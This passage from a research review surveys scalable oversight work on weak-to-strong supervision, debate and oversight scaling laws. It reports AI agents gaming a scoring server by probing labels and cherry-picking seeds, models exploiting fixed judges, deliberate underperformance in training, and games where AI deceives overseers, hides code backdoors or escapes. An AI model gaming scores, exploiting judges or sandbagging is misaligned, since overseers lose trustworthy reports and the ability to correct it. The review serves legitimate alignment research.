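Suppose the supervisor misclassifies a sarcastic review, assigning it a 70% chance of being favourable, while the student detects the sarcasm and assigns 10%. Plain training would push the student towards 70%. The confidence loss mixes the supervisor's 70% with the student's own prediction, rounded down to 0%. The largest students had an α of 0.75, so their target is 0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 0%, or 17.5%, which is close to the student's original 10%.

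The weight α rises from zero to 0.75 over the first fifth of training, so the student first learns the task from the labels and relies on its own answers only later. Once α reaches 0.75, the target always puts at least 75% probability on the answer the student already favours.

The confidence loss also preserves the student's own mistakes. If the review were sincere and the supervisor right, the target would still be 17.5%. So the method should help only if the student is usually right when the two disagree. That is reasonable to expect when GPT-4 disagrees with a GPT-2-level model, but less so when the models are close in ability. Burns and colleagues found that, with smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training.

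The method seems to have worked as intended with large students. They copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and on a few datasets they agreed with the correct labels more often than with the labels they had trained on. But the method is hard to use outside simple classification, because the rounding rule depends on a rough estimate of what fraction of answers should be "yes" (half, in these experiments), and a task like writing an essay has no such fraction.

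### The reward-modelling result

Reward modelling is the task closest to real alignment training, because RLHF uses a reward model to train the assistant. It also had the worst results with plain training. Burns and colleagues improved them by first training the student to predict the text of the replies, without telling it which ones people preferred. When they also stopped training at the best point, PGR reached 0.3 to 0.4, but they chose that point using correct labels, which a real supervisor would not have. Some of the replies came from people or stronger models, which may have helped the student.

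The "correct" label on this task was whichever reply a human rater had preferred, so a PGR of 1 would mean only that a small model's labels had worked as well as human labels. It would not show that the student could recognise good replies that people misjudge. The experiment also did not use the reward models to train an assistant. In debate experiments, models trained against a fixed judge found weaknesses in it that no fixed test would have revealed, and an assistant trained against these reward models could do the same.

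The low score is also hard to interpret, because Burns and colleagues leave open why results were so much worse on reward modelling than on language tasks. One possibility is that pretraining teaches a model to recognise a favourable review but can't teach it what OpenAI's raters prefer in a chatbot. In that case the small model would have had to teach the student something new, which weak supervision was never expected to do well.

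### A replication with open models

EleutherAI repeated the language experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as the student. The student beat its supervisor on 21 of 25 datasets. On the other four, all the models scored almost perfectly.

The group tried several ways to improve on this, but none helped consistently. It had the student relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and repeated the process. It also tried removing examples whose labels fitted badly with the student's internal activations, and training only on examples the student was unsure about. The methods that used activations gave poor results on many datasets.

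The confidence loss came closest to helping. It did better than plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, which would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. However, tests that included the size of each difference were not significant (p = .135 and p = .079), so its drops in performance were probably larger than its gains. EleutherAI points out that the confidence loss also made little difference to models of about this size in 2023. The replication therefore confirms the basic effect but doesn't test the large improvement reported for GPT-4.

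Because the results varied so much between datasets, EleutherAI concludes that developers would need a more reliable signal to check whether a student had generalised well. Without correct answers, they could not tell whether a method had helped or done harm on a given dataset.

### Nine Claude agents look for a better method

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents did the research. The agents worked on training a model to pick the better of two chat replies. The supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion.

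Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 hours in total, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague suggestion about where to start. The agents shared findings on a forum and sent their students' predictions to a server, which returned a PGR. Without separate starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score.

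One method that scored 0.93 made only light use of the supervisor. It searched the student's activations for a signal that reversed when the two replies were swapped, as a judgment of which reply is better should. It used the supervisor's labels to determine which direction of the signal meant "better" and to help choose training examples. It then adjusted the student until its choices were confident and did not depend on the order of the replies. Most of the information therefore came from the student. This is fine if the student's most consistent way of ranking replies is the intended one, but consistency alone can't establish that.

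The score of 0.97 probably overstates how well the methods work, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts and so tuned their methods to the test. Results on new tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 at checking mathematical answers and 0.47 at checking code. The best method tuned by people scored about half as much on code. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied on the judgement the strong model had before any training, which Wen and colleagues found was much weaker on code.

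Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own preference data and production training system. It raised the score by half a point, which was within the noise. They identify it as a method that had scored 0.78, and they report no production test of the one that scored 0.97. However, Anthropic and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* both describe the tested method as the agents' best, and the Decoder article reported that "the results vanished in production".

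The method they tested uses the strong model's own preferences to estimate how likely the supervisor is to be wrong about each label, corrects the labels accordingly and trains the student on the result. On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers had asked it only for an immediate choice between A and B, and suspect that letting it reason first would have worked better. The result therefore shows only that this method failed to transfer when the model's preferences were collected this way.

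The agents also tried to raise their scores without solving the problem, in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the supervisor.
- On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or worked out which model had written each program and which models were usually wrong.
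- Agents changed one answer at a time and watched the score, which revealed the correct label.
- One agent trained many copies with different random seeds and kept the luckiest, then used it to train the next generation.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. Limiting submissions helped little unless the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours, because the agents budgeted their attempts.

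The whole search depended on a score that the server computed from correct labels. People supervising a superhuman model would have no such score. They could only use methods found on tasks with known answers and hope they worked on other tasks, so the drop from 0.97 to 0.47 on code matters more here than outperforming the human researchers.

### What pretraining contributes

The usual explanation for weak-to-strong generalization is that the student already knows most of the task, and the labels only show it which of its abilities to use. Burns and colleagues found some support for this. Training a model on weak labels, despite their errors, made the right answers easier to find in its activations. A simple classifier trained on the original model's activations with correct labels was right 72% of the time on a group of language tasks. After the model was trained on weak labels, a new classifier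 of the same kind was right 78% of the time. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82% accuracy.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tried the experiment with images. The student had been pretrained on unlabeled images, so it had never seen an example of the task. Its supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which was 56.6% accurate. The student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 0.42.

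Yao, Wang and colleagues tested the explanation more directly in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) by comparing hundreds of saved versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models from different stages of pretraining. Only the later versions beat their supervisors, and the shift from failure to success was fairly abrupt.

The theory describes a task as a direction in a high-dimensional space, and learning as turning the model towards that direction. A randomly initialized model starts almost at right angles to it and, in this setting, learns nothing useful even from correct labels. Pretraining brings the model close enough for training on faulty labels to turn it further towards the target. The proof covers only starting points within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the target, depending on the type of network, though simulations worked from as far away as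 50 degrees. The supervisor's bias, meaning the errors that remain after random ones average out, limits the improvement.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a related result for small two-layer networks. Pretraining narrows down where the student must search for the relevant feature, and the weak labels identify its exact direction. If the data have 10,000 dimensions and pretraining narrows the search to 100, the student needs on the order of 1,000 examples. Without that narrowing, any method would need at least about 10,000, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. Ordinary training on correct labels can also make the model forget similar tasks, which their weak-to-strong procedure avoids. However, the proof assumes a supervisor that has almost mastered the task, and the supervisor's errors limit the student's guaranteed accuracy. The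 result therefore explains how weak labels can bring out existing knowledge better than it explains how a student could outperform a poor supervisor.

Reinforcement learning seems to depend on pretraining in a similar way. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained models with few examples, noisy rewards or rewards based on their own outputs. Whether the models improved on new problems depended mostly on what they had learned beforehand and on whether their written reasoning supported their answers. Models whose reasoning did not support their answers quickly reached high rewards by memorising.

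Pretraining may not be the only reason a student outperforms its teacher. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists earlier theories that attribute the effect to the student's greater capacity, early stopping or stronger limits on how closely it can fit the labels, and examines whether the student needs any such advantage. These theories are compatible with the pretraining explanation, since different mechanisms could produce the effect in different settings.

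### When the data change

A student often loses its advantage over its supervisor when the data changes, though it should keep that advantage if it has learned the task itself. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025), supervisors labeled images unlike those they had learned from. The student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted image.

Le, Cao and colleagues found a similar weakness in reward models (*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, 2026). They trained each student on one dataset of human preferences and tested it on others of the same broad kind, such as judgements about harmless replies. One Qwen student beat its supervisor by 1.48 percentage points on the dataset it was trained on, but by only 0.52 points on another.

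The confidence loss did not solve this. On one collection it produced a performance gap recovered (PGR) of about 15, but only because the ceiling was barely above the supervisor and the student happened to score well above both. On a different collection the same student scored 0.39 points below its supervisor.

Le and colleagues suspect that training on weak labels overwrites general knowledge from pretraining with patterns specific to one dataset, so they penalised large differences between the student's activations and those of the original model. This method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but one student still scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on new data. The partial success fits the theory that the student's advantage comes from knowledge gained in pretraining, and suggests that the training meant to bring out this knowledge can also damage it.

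### Would a student copy human errors?

The main objection to weak-to-strong supervision is that people make systematic, predictable mistakes, which a capable student could learn along with the task. According to EleutherAI, the labels are better evidence for the rule "answer as the supervisor would" than for "answer correctly", because the first rule fits every label. The student learns the second only if pretraining has made it much more natural, and this preference becomes harder to maintain as the number of labels grows.

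In the 2023 experiments, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose and then fell within the student's first pass through the data. On language tasks, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end.

Burns and colleagues then varied the type of label error while keeping the number of errors the same. When they flipped labels at random, the student was far more accurate than its labels. When a supervisor based its answers on part of the information the student used, the student could reproduce the supervisor's mistakes and barely improved on it. Flipping the labels of the longest questions created an easy pattern, which students learned much faster than a real supervisor's errors.

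The most extreme test added the supervisor's opinion to every question, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then match every label by repeating that opinion. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05, though a few tasks still showed real gains.

Supporters can reply that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. If this trend continued, the problem would shrink as models improved. The confidence loss reduced copying further, and better methods might reduce it more.

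But this reply runs into the problem of imitation saliency, because the students had no practice at predicting small models, while future models will have had plenty at predicting people. The test with the added opinion is closer to that situation, although it exaggerates the problem, since a real student would have to work out what a person would say. On present evidence, the objection is stronger than the reply, because it concerns familiar errors and the reply shows only that students have trouble copying unfamiliar ones.

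The confidence loss can also reinforce human errors. It helps when the student disagrees with the supervisor and is right, but if both have picked up the same popular misconception, the student from its training text and the supervisor from other people, it makes the student more confident in the mistake. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies supervisors with systematic biases and proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. That remedy also depends on the student's confident answers being right.

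People are also likely to label easy cases well and hard ones badly. Burns and colleagues simulated this by training models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles only. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those in training, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before this training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well across the full range of difficulty.

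Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out which errors a student copies in a simple mathematical setting. Suppose a supervisor estimates house prices from floor area and house number, and the student can't see the house numbers. If the supervisor overvalues floor area, the student copies the error in full. If the supervisor undervalues houses numbered 13 out of superstition, the student averages the error out. But if buyers really do pay less for those houses, the student loses a correct adjustment.

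Unlabelled data can't show which of these has happened. Li and Cai give an example of two possible worlds that have the same inputs, supervisors and students, and differ only in the correct answers. In one world, training a student on the first supervisor's labels raises the average squared error from 3.25 to 4.25. In the other, it lowers the error from 11.25 to 8.25. More students, or more data without correct answers, would not help anyone tell the two worlds apart.

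Li and Cai show that the number of correct labels needed to choose between supervisors doesn't grow with the size of the student's internal representation, so a fairly small trusted set may be enough. Their proofs cover only students that learn in a linear way, which excludes ordinary training of a language model. Someone would also still have to produce the trusted labels for tasks beyond human ability. Burns and colleagues see weak-to-strong training as a complement to methods such as debate and amplification, which aim to improve the labels themselves.

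## What experiments on current models can show about superhuman ones

Researchers could score their experiments on debate, amplification and weak-to-strong supervision because they had the right answers, or at least labels they treated as right. Nobody would have such answers for the hardest questions put to a superhuman system, so applying results from current models to such a system requires further assumptions.

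Julian Michael described the usual inference in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. If a method lets non-experts supervise a model as well as experts could, that is evidence that experts using the same method could supervise a model that surpasses them. For example, if debate let students assess diagnoses as well as doctors do, doctors judging debates might be able to assess diagnoses that no doctor could make.

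For debate, the reasoning behind an experiment goes like this:

1. Debate keeps verdicts accurate even when the debaters far surpass the judge, as long as the judge is good enough, the debaters play well and the question suits debate.
2. The experiment meets those conditions.
3. Judges in the experiment should therefore be more accurate with debate than without it.

If judges do no better with debate than without it, either debate doesn't work as claimed or the experiment didn't meet the conditions the claim assumes. If they do better, debate has worked when the gap between judges and debaters is small. Applying that result to superhuman models still requires an argument that nothing important changes as the gap grows.

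### A null result from short debates

Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of written argument did not help people answer questions about stories. This counts against the idea that competent arguments on both sides will help any judge. But supporters of debate can reply that nobody had trained the writers to win, that judges could not question them, and that the debates were too short.

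The reply about length has a limit, because *AI safety via debate* requires judges to settle on a view within a reasonably short debate. A few more rounds might help if judges are still changing their minds when a debate stops, but probably won't if they have settled on the wrong answer. If judges keep changing their minds for as long as anyone has time to listen, debate has failed to meet the paper's requirement.

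Some null results probably come from weak critics. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking that the critic is better than the judge and that the judge verifies the critic's claims before anyone relies on debate. But this check requires known correct answers, so developers could not run it on questions that nobody can answer.

Michael said that debate would probably need as much investment as companies put into RLHF before it could compete. If he is right, a small experiment that finds no benefit is only weak evidence against debate. To keep the claim testable, supporters would have to say beforehand how much investment is enough.

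### A positive result in mathematics

When Michael gave his talk, experiments had shown that debate could make a judge more accurate, but not that training a model on the judge's verdicts made the model more accurate. Google DeepMind's 2026 training runs showed the latter for competition mathematics, where debate recovered about 45% of the gap. The trained model was only slightly more capable than its judge, though, solving about eight percentage points more of the problems at its peak.

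Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and the model it supervised had similar architectures and training data. A person supervising a superhuman system might make different kinds of mistakes. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) note in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that researchers can compare human judgements with the truth in mathematics, but good judgement there may not carry over to questions without checkable answers. On those questions, researchers can look for known biases but may miss others.

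The experiment may also have understated what debate can do, because the judge had to rule on the final answer, which is harder than only confirming a flaw.

Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* argues that if debate training doesn't help on tasks with checkable answers, it "almost certainly won't" help on vaguer ones. Failure in mathematics would be a bad sign, but this claim seems a little too strong, because the newer debate protocols are better suited to arguments from many separate pieces of evidence than to proofs.

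Another researcher working on debate is more optimistic. He thinks current models already give good reason to expect that what they learn on checkable tasks will carry over to vaguer ones. In his view, the practical issue is how many resources it would take to make this transfer more reliable through debate.

### Failures that better models might not fix

Some failures should disappear as debaters improve. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations in its debates about stories, and the small models that Guan and Hou trained offered subclaims that were barely related to the original claim. Both results are weak evidence about skilled debaters.

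Barnes and Christiano's method for constructing obfuscated arguments, by contrast, doesn't depend on either debater playing badly. A dishonest debater needs relevant subclaims that neither side can assess, and a more capable debater should find them more easily. A more capable opponent would also find more flaws, so the problem might not get worse, but better debaters alone would not remove it.

Judge hacking also seems likely to persist. In every setup the DeepMind team tried, a model trained without an opponent learned to exploit the judge. In their blog post, Kenton and colleagues suggest that strong training will lead a model to find the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something prevents this.

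The critic, Bob, also has the advantage of going second. He reads Alice's solution before deciding how to attack it, while Alice has to write a solution that will withstand any attack he chooses. Bob's capital letters may have worked only because of quirks in that particular judge, but going second would still help him if the judge were better.

### Oversight success as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate how oversight changes with the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. They used 14 language models and four games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that is trying to deceive it or escape.

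They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' replies. It uses the Elo scale, best known from chess, on which a lead of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91%. The method had four steps:

1. Play the models against each other and record how often each Guard beats each Houdini.
2. Use the results to give each model two ratings for the game, one as Guard and one as Houdini.
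3. Fit lines that show how these ratings change with general ability.
4. Use the lines to calculate a Guard's chance of success at a chosen gap.

The last step allows for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose a Guard beats an equally capable Houdini 91% of the time, and skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability. Against a Houdini 400 points stronger, the Guard wins 50% of the time. With one model halfway between them, each step succeeds 76% of the time and the whole chain 58%. With two evenly spaced models between them, the chain's success rate falls to 56%, because the extra step adds more risk than the smaller gaps remove.

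These are the estimates for a gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for each game:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find and vote out one secret opponent in a group of six | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a hidden flaw | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

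The estimate for debate is less than two percentage points better than guessing. It looks far higher than the estimates for the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, while random play almost never wins those games. The trend within the tested range was more encouraging. On three of four question sets, judges did better as their general ability rose, while more capable debaters were not clearly harder to judge.

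The 400-point figures are extrapolations, since the models' Arena ratings ran from 1,103 to 1,377, a gap of only 274 points. The calculation assumes that the lines stay straight beyond that gap and that the steps in a chain don't affect each other. Arena ratings also partly reflect what people like in a reply. Finally, Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive rather than training them to.

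The fitted lines can also mislead because they don't show why one side wins. In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but the working ones were no harder to detect. Once nearly every backdoor worked, this advantage would stop growing, and a line fitted to earlier models would overstate the danger. If models instead became better at hiding backdoors, the line could understate the danger.

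### Each generation judging the next

Kenton and colleagues give a reason to care less about large gaps between the judge and the model it judges: developers may use each generation of models to judge the next. A weaker model judging a slightly stronger one could then be close to the real situation. In their blog post, they call this their best guess about how AI will develop. People would write the rules of the debates, audit the results and improve the protocol, but wouldn't evaluate most outputs themselves.

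This makes experiments at small gaps more relevant, but they test only one step of the process. If each step independently has a 95% chance of going well, ten in a row will all go well only about 60% of the time. Real steps may not be independent, because a judge that can't detect a certain kind of flaw may let it into its successor, which then judges the next model with the same blind spot.

DeepMind's experiment kept the judge fixed and never used the trained model to judge a successor, so it did not test a chain. The closest evidence comes from Burns and colleagues, who found that bootstrapping through models of increasing size helped with chess puzzles but not with reward models.

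The human audit is also a problem, because each new model is further ahead of its human auditors than the last, even if the gap between generations stays small. Experiments with model judges don't show whether people could still notice that the process had gone wrong.

### How reliable oversight needs to be

Barnes calls for very high reliability, not just a gain over a baseline. One of her reasons is that showing a statistically significant gain takes many debates, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. One of the researchers behind prover-estimator debate agreed, and said this high standard had set Barnes's experiments apart from some later ones.

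Showing that judges are very accurate can take fewer debates than detecting a modest improvement in their accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 70%, researchers need about 700 debates, half with each method. But if judges get 29 debates in a row right, that is significant evidence, at the usual 5% level, that their accuracy is above 90%. With so few debates, researchers could spend hours on each. Showing accuracy above 99% in this way would take 299 correct judgments in a row.

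Gains over a baseline help researchers choose between methods, but they don't show whether a method is safe to rely on. Buhl and colleagues imagine an AI agent that does research in an offline data centre for 12 hours and then sends out a paper. They ask how many bad actions it would take to sabotage the research, and whether the agent's error rate would allow that many.

Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions and needs 20 bad ones to sabotage the work. At an error rate of 1%, about ten of its actions would be bad, and at 5%, about 50. Cutting the rate from 8% to 5% could be a highly significant improvement and still leave the agent able to succeed. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as possible, because a scheming model might misbehave exactly where the judge can't catch it, a possibility that average accuracy doesn't rule out.

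### Models that hold back

The safety case also depends on the model not deliberately underperforming during training. For example, a critic might know an argument that would expose a certain kind of lie but never use it, so training would never reinforce the argument and people would never learn of it. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking, and say researchers know very little about how serious it is or how to prevent it.

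No study of debate, amplification or weak-to-strong supervision seems to have tested a model that deliberately withholds effort in training, though researchers have studied this behaviour in other work. DeepMind tested a model told to give wrong answers, but the team described that test as mild.

Successful experiments can be hard to interpret because a model may stop improving either when it reaches its limit or when it is holding back. One proposed check is to sample many answers from a trusted model and keep the best, which gives an estimate of how much training should improve performance. A model that improves less than this may be holding back. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that this or any other current method can rule that out.

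### Use in training released models

Evidence from everyday use could fill some of these gaps, but no developer appears to have documented using debate, amplification or weak-to-strong supervision to train a released frontier model. Some may have done so without disclosing it, since companies keep many details of training private. DeepMind presents its debate training as research, and Anthropic's trial of a weak-to-strong method on its production training system produced no clear gain. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* calls labs "increasingly likely" to train with methods like debate, but this is a forecast.

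Related methods are already in use outside training. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) describes a model that reviews every code change proposed inside OpenAI. More than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive, but this doesn't measure how many bugs the model missed. Real use also revealed complications that fixed tests had not, and Trębacz warns that developers may rely on the reviewer too much.

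Scale AI's *Building Autoraters for Expert Level Reasoning Data* comes closer to debate. Two models solve a problem separately, then debate if they disagree with each other or with the solution under review, and a third model gives the verdict. The company uses this to check data quality, which differs from training models to win debates.

### What a refuting experiment would need

A failed experiment would count heavily against debate only if it ruled out the usual excuses. It would need:

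- Questions that the experimenters can answer but the judges can't answer alone. Some should come from outside mathematics, and some should involve long arguments designed to hide a flaw.
- A critic that has already proved better than the judge at recognising wrong answers.
- Debaters trained until neither can improve against the other, with checks that neither is holding back.
- Well-trained judges who can question the debaters and who give their opinion after every statement.
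- Several sizes of gap, with the same judges assessing increasingly capable debaters.
- A required level of accuracy and a maximum length of debate that supporters accept in advance.

Suppose judges in such an experiment were right 95% of the time at the smallest gap and 70% at the largest, mostly because honest debaters could not expose the lies. Supporters could no longer blame weak debaters, careless judges or short debates. The result would refute the claim for those rules and kinds of questions, though a different protocol might still work.

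Amplification would need a similar test in which people split realistic questions themselves, over several rounds of distillation. Weak-to-strong supervision would need a test in which people provide the labels and make mistakes that the student could easily learn to predict.
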